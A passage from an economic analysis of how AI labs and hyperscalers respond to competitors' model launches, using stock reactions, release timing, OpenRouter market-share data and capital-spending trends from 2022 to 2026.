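| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Amazon | +0.2 | −3.0 |
| Microsoft | −2.1 | −0.5 |
| OpenAI (futures) | none traded | −5.0 |
| Anthropic (futures) | none traded | −1.8 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| Tencent | +1.4 | −1.3 |
| Xiaomi | +0.7 | +3.9 |
| MiniMax | not available | −17.1 |
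| Zhipu AI | not available | −35.1 |

The overall market fell by almost the same amount both times, but different companies lost the most. Taboga interprets this as investors taking R1 as news about how much computing power AI needs, and so selling shares in the companies that supply it, but taking K3 as news of another model supplier, which hurt the labs most like Moonshot. Zhipu AI had the highest-scoring open model until K3 appeared. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi also publish open models, but they have other large businesses.

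Taboga treats these patterns as descriptive, because other news could have caused much of the movement. Both periods came during earnings seasons, and in July investors were also reassessing chip companies while the war between the United States and Iran escalated. Such news could have deepened the falls or offset part of them, so a launch's effect could be smaller or larger than the fall in prices. The figures are also raw price changes, with no estimate of how the shares would have moved without the launches. The OpenAI and Anthropic futures trade on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can make prices unreliable.

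Press accounts of July 2026 support this caution. Fortune (2026) reported that a sell-off in chip shares had already begun before K3 appeared, and The Next Web listed disappointing company results and fears about interest rates among the other causes.

The R1 episode is less doubtful than the K3 one, though. After subtracting the fall in the Nasdaq 100, as a crude allowance for the market, Nvidia was down 14 per cent after R1 but only 1.5 per cent after K3. A fall of 14 per cent in one trading day, from Friday's close to Monday's, is hard to attribute to an ordinary earnings season. If R1 caused it, investors expected companies to buy fewer chips than they had planned, which is the opposite of a speed-up.

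### Why a cheap rival could cut spending or raise it

Suppose a new method lets developers do the same work with one k-th of the computing power, and prices fall in proportion. If customers respond by using k^e times as much AI, where e measures how sensitive they are to price, total demand for computing power changes by a factor of

k^e / k = k^(e − 1).

With k = 10 and e = 0.5, usage triples but demand for computing power falls by 68 per cent. With e = 1.5, usage rises about 32-fold and demand for computing power triples. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox.

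Spending after R1 looks much more like the second case. Taboga reports that Nvidia's quarterly revenue grew from $44 billion in the quarter ending April 2025 to $82 billion a year later. Weekly usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, rose from 0.53 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 58 trillion in July 2026. The share of closed models from the four leading American labs fell from 64 to 23 per cent, yet their usage still grew nearly 40-fold. But demand was growing before R1, and newer models use more tokens per task. These figures contradict the prediction that cheap models would shrink the industry's spending, but they don't show that R1 raised it.

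Deciding how much research to do is different, because cheaper competition may shrink the profits from a better model. In the example based on Lee and Wilde's model of a research race, a firm raises its discovery rate from 0.53 to 0.63 when its rivals' combined rate doubles from 0.25 to 0.5. If the same news also cuts the value of the prize by 21 per cent, the firm's rate stays at 0.53, and a larger cut lowers it.

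Thin profits on models hurt cloud companies less than AI labs, because cloud companies rent out computing power whichever model a customer uses. In Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment*, the investor Gavin Baker argued that lower margins for AI labs are good for chipmakers, power suppliers and cloud companies. A cheap open model could therefore lead Amazon to build more data centres while a lab with no other business cuts its research, and the growth would hide the lab's cuts in industry totals.

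### What American companies did after R1

On the evening of 27 January 2025, the day Nvidia's shares fell, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called R1 impressive for its price and added, "we will pull up some releases" (The Hill's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model ‘impressive’*). Chief executives of AI labs rarely say publicly that a competitor's launch will bring forward their own releases.

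Altman's post is good evidence that OpenAI brought releases forward, but it doesn't show by how much, because he did not name the releases or give their original dates. BGR guessed that he meant o3, a model OpenAI had already unveiled. If so, OpenAI had planned the release before R1, and only the date could have changed. A lab can bring a release forward by days or weeks only if the model is nearly finished, so we can learn little about research from the post. According to The Standard's *Sam Altman Praises DeepSeek R1 and Promises More From OpenAI*, Altman also seemed to push back on the idea that progress would now be cheap.

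The large cloud companies kept increasing their budgets. Alphabet forecast in February that it would spend $75 billion on capital projects in 2025, 43 per cent more than in 2024. In July it raised the figure to $85 billion, and Pichai cited demand from cloud customers (PYMNTS, *Pichai*, 2025). *Big Takeaways From Big Tech Earnings* (Barron's, 2025) reported that Meta also raised its forecast during the year and said it would spend significantly more in 2026, and that Amazon was on course to spend about $115 billion in 2025.

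The February forecast came two weeks after R1, which is very little time to rework a budget of that size. The July increase came late enough for R1 to have contributed, but Alphabet gave another reason and was already spending more each year. R1 did not lead these companies to cut their plans, and there is no good evidence that it led them to expand.

Developers of closed models could still charge much more than developers of open ones. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models handled about 80 per cent of OpenRouter's traffic between May and September 2025, although they cost around six times as much per token as open models. Open models reached about 90 per cent of closed models' performance. Customers were presumably paying for better performance, for reliability, or to avoid switching.

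### What American companies did after K3

Within days of K3's launch, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which overtook K3 on a widely used index, and Google released Gemini 3.6 Flash. Neither company could have trained a model in that time, so K3 can at most have changed the release dates. Anthropic may have had another reason to release a new model. The US government had abruptly withdrawn Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models a month before K3's launch, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026).

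On 30 July, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model of that generation, by 80 per cent and the price of the mid-range Terra by 20 per cent. It left the price of Sol, the strongest, unchanged. Ars Technica's *OpenAI and Anthropic in price war as Chinese AI rivals gain ground* (2026) linked the cuts to Chinese competition. The Decoder's *OpenAI goes full China pricing mode with an 80 percent cut* reported that OpenAI credited its own efficiency gains. Both explanations could be true, since efficiency gains would help OpenAI afford price cuts made in response to competition.

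The prices suggest that K3 was not the main target. Luna cost $6 per million output tokens before the cut, already far less than K3's $15, so OpenAI had little need to cut it by 80 per cent to compete with K3. Competition from cheaper models is a more likely cause. Companies were moving to them before K3 came out, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), and Grok 4.5 had also undercut the leading labs at about the same time. The Terra cut is more likely to have been a response to K3, because OpenAI lowered Terra's output price from $15, the same as K3's, to $12.

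The cloud companies reported results in the two weeks after K3's launch, which makes it possible to compare their spending plans with those from before it. Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) lists their forecasts of capital spending for 2026:

| Billions of dollars | January | April | July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 |
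| Microsoft | over 140 (estimate) | 190 | 175 |

Microsoft's apparent cut comes from an accounting change. The company now assumes its buildings will last 25 years rather than 15, which moves some leases out of capital spending, and its plan is otherwise unchanged (Microsoft, 2026). Amazon attributed its extra $20 billion to higher memory costs, according to Fortune (2026), so the increase adds no computing power.

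Microsoft's January figure was only an estimate, so this comparison excludes it. The combined midpoint of the other three companies' plans rose by $15 billion between January and April and by $37.5 billion between April and July. Without Amazon's memory costs, the second rise is $17.5 billion, about the same as the rise before K3. Most of that $17.5 billion came from Alphabet, which announced its new forecast on 22 July, only six days after K3's launch. There is no sign in these figures that K3 sped up spending.

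The companies did not cut back either, despite pressure from investors. Alphabet's shares fell by more than 7 per cent the day after it raised its forecast and reported negative free cash flow for the first time since its 2004 flotation (Fortune (2026)). At Microsoft, the first analyst's question was about open and custom models. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, replied that the company saw "growing demand no matter what model is chosen". She later said that most of its capital spending went on processors with fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could slow down if demand weakened. Its unchanged plan is therefore more informative than it would be if the company had already committed all the money.

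Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because it had run out of computing capacity (Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). American competitors could conclude that a good model is worth much less without the data centres to serve it, which gave them a reason to keep building. But the cloud companies' forecasts do not separate spending on serving customers from investment in capabilities. Nearly 90 per cent of Microsoft's cloud revenue in the year to June 2026 came from customers other than frontier AI labs.

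### Whether open models provoke a different response

An open release could speed up competitors more than a closed one, because they can study the weights and build on them. It could also discourage investment, since few people will fund a company to build something that is already free. Altman emailed OpenAI's board in October 2022, before ChatGPT launched, to propose releasing a small open model about as capable as GPT-3. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded" (email quoted from court records in Willison, 2026).

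R1 and K3 can't settle the question, because each differed from competing models in more than its licence. R1 was also unusually cheap. Moonshot had promised to release K3's weights by 27 July, but had not yet done so when share prices fell and Alphabet raised its forecast.

Studies of bond markets cover more releases. Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi (2025) found that long-term interest rates on US government debt fell around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, by 1.5 percentage points in total. Nearly all the models they studied were closed. Their calculations imply that investors began to expect slower growth in consumption, or lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, whether great abundance or human extinction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) extended the study to 47 releases between late 2022 and 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

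With that many releases in less than three years, and a window of 15 trading days on each side of every release, an average day falls inside about two windows. Björkegren separates the overlapping effects by fitting

Δy_t = μ + Σ α(t − tᵢ) + Σ β(t − tⱼ) + ε_t,

where Δy_t is the change in the interest rate on day t and μ is the average daily trend. The first sum covers the open releases, on dates tᵢ, and the second the closed ones, on dates tⱼ. The value α(3), for instance, is the typical extra change three days after an open release. Both α and β are zero outside the windows, and ε_t is whatever remains unexplained. Adding up α or β over the window gives the total movement around that kind of release.

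The interest rate on 30-year government bonds had fallen 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points by 15 trading days after a closed release. It rose 0.11 to 0.15 points around open releases, so there was little effect when both kinds were pooled. The fall around closed releases and the difference between the two kinds held up in most of Björkegren's checks, but the rise around open releases was less certain. The models' performance, their distance from the frontier and whether the open ones were Chinese did not explain the pattern.

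One possible explanation is that open models let many more companies invest in AI, and their borrowing pushes interest rates up. Björkegren stresses that many other explanations would fit, and that the results show the releases' effect only if the release dates were unrelated to other news affecting bonds. Neither study measures what AI labs spend. The direct effect on a lab's costs would also be tiny, since a rate increase of 0.15 percentage points would add $15 million a year to the interest on $10 billion of debt.

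American companies' open releases are more direct evidence of a response. After R1, OpenAI published its gpt-oss models and Nvidia its Nemotron 3 family. Google also released open models, but it had begun its Gemma family in 2024. Meta moved in the opposite direction. Six months after R1, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source" (Axios, *Meta shares soar 10% on big earnings beat*, 2025). According to Ostrovsky's *Mistral* (2026), many leading AI companies had retreated from open models by April 2026.

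After K3, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led an open letter in support of open models, and Meta and Microsoft signed it. Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they sell mostly closed models (Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026)). Anthropic did not sign. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) reported that the letter was partly an attempt to prevent government restrictions. Because of that motive, and because signing required no spending, the letter is poor evidence of extra investment.

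In early October 2026, about eleven weeks after K3's launch, several Western companies released open models within a week (Capelouto, *The West's open-source AI race kicks into high gear*, 2026). K3 could have influenced the decision to publish them, but Western companies already had open models in development. In March, four months before K3, Nvidia had announced that it would build one with the French lab Mistral as the basis for its next Nemotron family (TestingCatalog, *Mistral and Nvidia join forces to co-develop open-source models*, 2026). Eleven weeks is long enough to adapt an existing model, but probably too short to plan and train a large new one. If K3 prompted some of the October releases, it more likely changed which models companies released openly than how much they spent on building them.

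## Release dates from 2024 to 2026 and OpenAI's response to Gemini 3

The best-documented case of a lab rearranging its work after a rival's launch is OpenAI's response to Gemini 3. Google launched Gemini 3 Pro on 18 November 2025, and it beat OpenAI's best model on several benchmarks. On 1 December, Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to staff, using the same phrase Google's managers had used about ChatGPT three years earlier. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a "surge" of work on ChatGPT.

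### What OpenAI moved and what it postponed

Altman wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable and more personalized, and to answer a wider range of questions. MacRumors' *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025) adds image generation to his priorities. To focus on these improvements, OpenAI delayed work on advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *OpenAI’s ‘code red’ forces slowdown in health AI agents*. PPC Land reported that Altman encouraged temporary transfers between teams and that the people responsible for improving ChatGPT would hold daily calls. None of these reports gives the number of people who changed teams.

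| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 November 2025 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.1 |
| 18 November | Google launches Gemini 3 Pro |
| 24 November | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 4.5 |
| 1 December | Altman declares the code red |
| 11 December | OpenAI releases GPT-5.2 |
| 16 December | OpenAI releases a new image model |
| Late January 2026 | OpenAI plans to end the code red with another large update |

Anthropic's launch a week before the memo makes it harder to attribute OpenAI's whole response to Gemini 3. About a month earlier, Axios had privately asked top AI executives which American rival they feared most, and all of them named Google, according to its article *Google creates "code red" scramble for its AI rivals*. OpenAI may therefore have begun to respond before 18 November.

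The memo is good evidence that OpenAI moved effort between projects, but it doesn't show that the company's total investment in capabilities rose. An employee who stops building an advertising system to make ChatGPT more reliable has moved from one commercial project to another. Some of the effort may even have come out of research. Citing The Wall Street Journal, Keegan wrote in *OpenAI races to release updated ChatGPT in response to Gemini* that Altman had told teams to pause both the Sora 2 video app and work on the company's long-term goal of human-level AI. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*, drawing on the same newspaper, says only that OpenAI "may have to pause" the long-term work. If OpenAI did move a fifth of its long-term researchers to ChatGPT for eight weeks, it lost the equivalent of about a week and a half of the whole group's research.

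There is also no sign that OpenAI bought more computing power because of Gemini 3. Keegan puts the deals it had already signed at $1.4 trillion. OpenAI did direct more of its existing resources to ChatGPT, which could have protected later investment because it needed ChatGPT's revenue to pay for those deals. But it also postponed advertising, which delayed a new source of revenue.

OpenAI always meant the code red to be temporary. Fortune (2025) reported that it would last eight weeks, longer than earlier ones because of the holidays. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025) that the company had declared code reds before when it wanted staff to drop less important tasks and concentrate on one goal. In *Sam Altman says Google is still a huge threat*, Kicevski (2025) reported that Altman expected to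 declare one perhaps twice a year. A code red is weak evidence of an exceptional reaction if OpenAI declares one that often. Altman also said, according to Windows Central, that Gemini 3 had hurt ChatGPT's figures less than OpenAI had feared.

### How far GPT-5.2 moved

*OpenAI Accelerates GPT-5.2 Launch to Next Week Amid 'Code Red'* (iClarified, 2025) cites a report by The Verge that OpenAI moved GPT-5.2's planned release from later in December to 9 December because of Gemini 3. The model came out on 11 December. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, denied that the code red was the reason for releasing it that week, though she said it had helped with the release. *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* (Kahn, 2025) quotes her as saying that the model had been "in the works for a while".

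These accounts disagree about the date, but both imply that OpenAI had largely built the model before the memo. Outside customers had been testing it for several weeks. Its knowledge cutoff was 31 August 2025 (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5.2*), eleven weeks before Gemini 3 launched. If OpenAI would otherwise have released it by the end of December, Gemini 3 brought the release forward by at most 20 days. This is a case of pull-forward, and its direct effect on the frontier was over by the new year.

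Release intervals alone can make a speedup look much larger than it was. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 only 29 days after that. But GPT-5.1 was probably a revision of the same underlying model as GPT-5, since both had a knowledge cutoff of September 2024. GPT-5.2's cutoff was eleven months later. OpenAI executives said they were developing several releases at once, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates ChatGPT after "Code Red" scramble* (2025). Two releases developed in parallel can come out a month apart even if neither was sped up.

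### How fast a model loses customers

Even a few weeks matter to a lab, because newer models quickly take customers from older ones. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Yukun Zhang, Tianyang Zhang and Qiqi Xu measured how quickly this happens on OpenRouter, the marketplace whose growth Taboga also reports. They used its archived web pages to reconstruct weekly sales from February 2024 to October 2026. They then calculated each model version's share of the revenue from all paid versions, with revenue defined as tokens processed multiplied by list price. They took measures of capability from an independent testing organization.

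A version counted as frontier if it was among the most capable tenth of those on sale when it appeared. Customers took about four weeks to adopt the typical frontier version. Twelve weeks after that, it had lost half of its share of revenue, and after a year it had about 4 per cent of the original share left. Frontier versions lost half their share of programming work in nine weeks and half their share of role-play in about seven months, while their share of translation did not fall. But OpenRouter's total revenue grew so fast that a version still on sale after a year typically earned almost as many dollars as before.

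To find out who took the lost share, Zhang and his co-authors used older versions as a yardstick. A version that is at least 26 weeks old and has kept its price should be about as attractive this week as last. If its share falls, its alternatives must have become more attractive, and the change in everyone else's share shows which ones. By this method, newer versions from rival developers took about four fifths of what a frontier version lost in its first year. The developer's own newer versions took between a tenth and a third, depending on how readily customers switch within one company's range. (The estimates can add up to more than the whole loss, because a version can also gain appeal in other ways.)

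The estimate of four fifths is uncertain. It comes from 28 versions, and its 95 per cent interval runs from 63 to 112 per cent. When the comparison is with versions at least a year old, the rivals' share drops to 53 per cent. OpenRouter's customers are also mostly software developers who can switch models easily, while a large company with a long contract will probably move more slowly. The data exclude consumer apps such as ChatGPT.

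The effect of a single launch is much harder to measure in these data than the total effect of competition. The average version's share is about 23 per cent lower in the four weeks after a rival releases something comparable than in the four weeks before, but it also fell by an average of 21 per cent in the few periods without a comparable release nearby. Zhang and his co-authors found only 310 of these periods, compared with more than 9,300 cases of a version facing a new rival. Most of the 310 involved versions far from the frontier, so they are not a good comparison group.

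Releases overlap just as much over longer periods. An average eight-week window contains three comparable releases, and the study found no relation between how much share a version lost in that time and how good the new rival was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80 per cent of OpenRouter's paid revenue in early 2025 and lost three quarters of that share within four weeks. Anthropic had just released the model's successor, and rivals released comparable models in the same weeks. The effect of Gemini 3 would be no easier to separate from the effects of the launches around it.

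Customers also switch slowly. Zhang and his co-authors estimate that only about a third of the eventual shift in share happens within three weeks of a change in the alternatives. If ChatGPT's users are as slow, OpenAI had seen less than a third of its eventual losses from Gemini 3 when Altman wrote his memo, 13 days after the launch. He was probably responding mostly to benchmark results and forecasts, which may be why he later found the damage smaller than he had feared.

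### New models instead of price cuts

Dutch brands in the study by Steenkamp and colleagues could answer a rival's promotion with one of their own, but AI developers do this much less. The price of a given level of capability on OpenRouter fell by 71 per cent a year, after adjusting for speed and other features, but nearly all of the fall came from new versions that offered more for the money. Developers of closed models changed the list price of an existing version in only 4.8 per cent of months, and changes to widely used models were as likely to be increases as cuts.

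Even DeepSeek's low prices did not start a general price war. Zhang, Zhang and Xu counted 17 price cuts among 246 paid models in the eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1, and five of those were DeepSeek's own. Models that had been expensive compared with DeepSeek's did become about 9 per cent cheaper on average. Price changes have become more common since then, and OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80 per cent in July 2026. But if labs usually respond to a rival's model with a new one, competition is more likely to lead to capability investment than it is in consumer goods, although the new model may be one that the lab had already nearly finished.

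A lab that stops releasing models will soon lose most of its business. In the study's demand model, such a lab loses share at a rate of

θ(1 − s)g,

where θ measures how strongly customers prefer more capable models, s is the lab's share of demand, and g is how fast its rivals' capability grows. Zhang and his co-authors measure capability in standard deviations across the models on sale. They estimate θ at 2.74 and g at about one standard deviation a year. A lab with 27 per cent of demand would lose about 87 per cent of its share in the first year. If every closed developer stopped improving at once, each would still lose about 41 per cent of its share in a year, because open models would go on improving. An agreement among the leading closed labs would therefore reduce the pressure on each of them but would not remove it.

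### Jump ahead or fall back

A lab that is losing customers has a reason to improve its models, but a rival's progress can also make an improvement less valuable. In the demand model, each version's share is proportional to e^(θk), where k is its capability. A rival's progress has two effects on what a small improvement is worth. The version now has fewer customers, so a given percentage gain brings in less money. But more customers are buying something else, so there are more of them to win back. Zhang and his co-authors show that the first effect is larger whenever the version's share of demand is below

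(1 + θ) / (2θ) = 68 per cent.

No version came close to that, and the highest share was 47 per cent, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in February 2025. This is lower than its share of paid revenue because the demand model also counts free and minor models. For small improvements, then, the labs' investments look like strategic substitutes, as in Loury's race.

Large improvements are different because profit is convex in capability, meaning each further step adds more profit than the last until a lab has about half of the market. If three equal labs each have 27 per cent of demand and one moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead, roughly three and a half months of normal progress, its share rises to 46 per cent. If it falls 0.3 standard deviations behind, its share drops to 14 per cent. The gain is larger than the loss, so a lab would prefer an even chance of either to staying level.

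The next table shows how the size of an improvement changes its value after a rival's launch, using the same model. The author calculated the figures without including the cost of the improvement, and assumed that the other labs do not react.

| Improvement (standard deviations) | Gain in share if all three labs were level | Gain in share if one rival has moved 0.3 ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7 points | 4.8 points |
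| 0.3 | 18.7 points | 16.3 points |
| 1.0 | 58.1 points | 59.5 points |

The rival's advance cuts the reward for the smallest improvement by about a sixth but slightly raises the reward for the largest. The reward stays the same for an improvement of about 0.87 standard deviations, or ten months of normal progress. A lab that reacts to a launch by investing more should therefore put the money into an ambitious new model rather than a minor update. Such a model would appear a year or more later, when few people would connect it with the launch.

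Zhang and his co-authors reach a similar conclusion about labs that choose how much to invest. In their simulation, a lab 0.3 standard deviations behind invests almost nothing, while one equally far ahead invests enough to keep up with the frontier. When the labs are level, each wants to jump ahead or fall back, and the simulation never reaches a stable outcome. This resembles the race studied by Fudenberg and colleagues, in which a follower either sprints or gives up.

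Unlike the laggard in the simulation, the leading labs have kept competing after falling behind, as Google did after ChatGPT and OpenAI did after Gemini 3. One reason may be that a lab keeps its data, methods and infrastructure when a model becomes obsolete. After a release that puts a developer well ahead of its usual position, its lead shrinks from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.33 in six months and 0.20 in a year. A single version loses its revenue much faster than that, so a lab that falls behind for a few months still has most of what it needs to catch up. The shrinking lead does not show that rivals sped up in response, because the frontier normally advances by about half a standard deviation in six months.

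### A game of release dates

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* also models the decision OpenAI faced in December 2025 about when to release a new version. Each month, two equal firms each choose whether to release a version at the current research frontier, at a fixed cost, or keep selling the old one. The frontier advances at the same speed whatever they do, so the model can show how competition changes release dates but not whether it speeds up research.

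If a release costs between 0.4 and 0.8 per cent of the market's annual revenue, each firm releases four to six times a year, about as often as the leading developers do, and follows its rival after one to two months. At a cost of 4 to 6 per cent, each releases little more than once a year, five to six months after its rival. Between 1 and 3 per cent, no stable pattern exists in which each firm follows a fixed rule.

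The lag of one to two months results mostly from firms taking turns. If two firms each release six times a year and alternate at even intervals, their releases will always be a month apart. The lag does not measure how quickly a lab could respond to a surprise. In the game, a firm waits after its rival's release until its own model is far enough behind to make a new one worth the cost.

In the game, competing firms release less often than they would under a planner who counts both firms' profits and customers' gains, which is the usual economic standard. This holds at every cost that Zhang and his co-authors tried. At a cost of 0.6 per cent, for example, the firms choose four releases a year, while the planner would choose twelve and a cartel maximising joint profits would choose three.

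The reason is that a better model has two effects its maker does not take into account. It takes profit from rivals, which is business stealing and encourages too many releases. It also gives customers more value than they pay for, which means that firms release too few. The study estimates the first effect at 74 per cent of the second, in a market of three equal developers:

(1 − s₀ − s) / (1 − s) = (1 − 0.19 − 0.27) / (1 − 0.27) = 0.74,

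where s is each developer's share and s₀ is the share of open and minor models. Customers who move over from those models benefit, and no closed developer loses profit when they do.

This calculation leaves out any harm from faster AI development, and including it could reverse the result. The benefit that customers don't pay for exceeds business stealing by 26 per cent of that benefit. If the harm to the rest of society were larger than this difference, labs would already be improving their models too fast. The study doesn't estimate this harm, so it can't show whether a lab that worries about catastrophes should hold a model back.

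### Testing the one-week gap

Anthropic had the largest weekly revenue on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks with complete data in the study. It released 8 of the 30 frontier versions that appeared in that time, and its median release came one week after a rival's frontier release. That gap is much shorter than the one to two months in the game, and could mean that Anthropic times its releases to respond to its rivals.

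Zhang and his co-authors do not test this, so the following test is the author's own calculation. It asks how short the gaps would be if Anthropic ignored its rivals. They released 22 frontier versions in about 116 weeks, or λ = 0.19 a week. If the dates are independent, the chance that a rival's release falls in the w weeks before one of Anthropic's is

1 − e^(−λw).

The median gap would then be 3.7 weeks, well above the one week observed. Each release would have a 17 per cent chance of a gap of one week or less. A median of one week requires gaps that short for about half of Anthropic's eight releases, and the chance of at least four is about 3 per cent. On its face, this is fairly good evidence against independent timing.

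But the data are weekly, so two models recorded in neighbouring weeks may be anywhere from one to 13 days apart. If the window is two weeks, the chance for each release rises to 32 per cent, and the chance that at least four of the eight fall within it rises to about 22 per cent, so that result would not be surprising. The chances rise similarly if rivals were releasing twice as often as average during the months when Anthropic was most active. Anthropic may also have released two versions on the same day, in which case the eight releases do not give eight independent dates.

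Common causes could also shorten the gaps. Labs avoid some weeks, such as the end-of-year holidays, and crowd their releases into the others. If they all avoided a quarter of the year, the 3 per cent would become about 8 per cent even if no lab reacted to another. In another example, *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Chinese developers released a wave of models around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, when people in China spend a lot of time online. It says several Western models followed, including Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 4 February, twelve days before Alibaba released Qwen 3.5, so the paper has at least that part of the order reversed.

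A short gap between releases doesn't show who reacted to whom, either. A rival that expects a new Claude may hurry to release its own model first. Anthropic would then appear to be responding when it released Claude a week later, even though it had kept to its original schedule. When OpenAI and Anthropic released cheaper models within hours of each other in September 2026, outsiders could infer very little from the order.

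The gaps between releases also depend on which releases a list includes. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* counts Meta's Llama 3 as a frontier release, though it was mainly a step forward for open models.

A second set of dates comes from *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026). The paper proposes that researchers who use AI models to analyse data should commit to a method and then apply it to the next model to be released. To show how long they would have to wait, it lists 20 general-purpose models that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI released between 7 August 2025 and 27 May 2026. From a random day in that period, the mean wait for the next model was 14.5 days, and the median was 10.3.

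Bunching makes the mean wait longer because it leaves long empty periods, and a random day is more likely to fall in one of those. If the 20 models had been evenly spaced, the mean wait would have been about 7.7 days. If the 18 dates between the first and the last had been random, the expected mean wait would have been 14.65 days, almost exactly what Thomas and colleagues found. Over these ten months there is no sign that the four companies' releases were more bunched than they would have been by chance.

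The author also used the list to repeat the test roughly for individual companies. Anthropic's six models came out a median of 13 days after the latest release by another company, compared with about 14.5 days if the timing were independent. For OpenAI, leaving out the first model on the list, the median was 14 days and the prediction is the same. Neither company seems to have followed its rivals unusually closely. Because the list includes some models that were not at the frontier and leaves out Chinese ones, these results do not directly contradict the one-week figure, but they do not support the idea that labs usually respond to each other's releases within days.

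Tests like these can only detect large or regular reactions. GPT-5.2 came just over two weeks after Claude Opus 4.5, an ordinary gap for these companies. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved the release because of Gemini 3, but the intervals alone would not have shown this.

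## Capital spending, funding and hiring since 2022

Spending figures track investment in capabilities more closely than release dates, which don't show how much labs invest. But companies mostly publish spending for the whole business rather than for AI research.

### Spending by the four largest companies

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft own most of the data centres that AI labs use. The research group Epoch AI estimates that these four companies and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The table uses figures and growth rates from Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective* and the companies' plans as of October 2026.

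| Billions of dollars | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (plans) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | not available | 84 | 135 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 92 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 | 135–145 |
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 | 170 |

The four spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Platformonomics.

Analysts disagree even about the totals. Platformonomics puts the four companies' 2025 spending at $416 billion, while Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) gives Bloomberg's figure of $359 billion. Such differences arise partly because many counts leave out finance leases, under which a company pays for servers over their useful life. These leases made up about a quarter of Microsoft's 2025 spending. Amazon's total also includes almost $40 billion for retail and other projects outside its cloud division,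 AWS.

The companies reacted differently to ChatGPT. Microsoft spent 45 per cent more in 2023 than in 2022, while AWS and Meta spent less. Microsoft was OpenAI's partner, so part of its increase supported the lab that had launched ChatGPT. Google declared an emergency within weeks but took more than a year to noticeably speed up its data centre construction. ChatGPT may well have changed Google's plans despite the delay, since data centres take time to build, but GPT-4 or other events that year may also have done so.

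Spending can also change for reasons unrelated to a rival's launch. In late 2024 Microsoft slowed construction, gave up large data-centre leases and told investors its spending would grow more slowly. It reversed that forecast a quarter later. Platformonomics notes that Microsoft and OpenAI were renegotiating their partnership at the time.

### Did spending break from its trend?

John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that growth had been particularly strong since ChatGPT's launch. One can check this by extending the earlier growth rate. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* gives yearly totals from 2020. It doesn't name the companies it counts, but its 2025 total matches Platformonomics' total for the four. Spending grew from $97 billion in 2020 to $159 billion in 2022, so the yearly growth rate was

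(159 / 97)^(1/2) − 1 = 28 per cent.

The trend for a later year t is 159 × 1.28^(t − 2022). The table's 2026 figure, $730 billion, is the midpoint of the four companies' combined plans.

| Billions of dollars | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 159 | 154 | 241 | 416 | 730 |
| Trend | 159 | 204 | 261 | 334 | 427 |
| Difference | 0 | −50 | −20 | +82 | +303 |

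Capital spending was below the trend for two years after ChatGPT's launch. From 2023 to 2025 the companies spent $811 billion, compared with $798 billion on the trend, so by the end of 2025 the later increase had only slightly more than offset the earlier shortfall. The large departure from trend came in 2026, more than three years after the launch.

The size of the gap depends on the base years. Voronoi puts spending at $23.8 billion in 2015 and $94.2 billion in 2020. The next table applies four growth rates to the 2022 total.

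| Base years | Growth per year | Gap in 2025 ($ billion) | Gap in 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | 32 per cent | +53 | +252 |
| 2020–2021 | 35 per cent | +24 | +201 |
| 2020–2022 | 28 per cent | +82 | +303 |
| 2021–2022 | 21 per cent | +132 | +385 |

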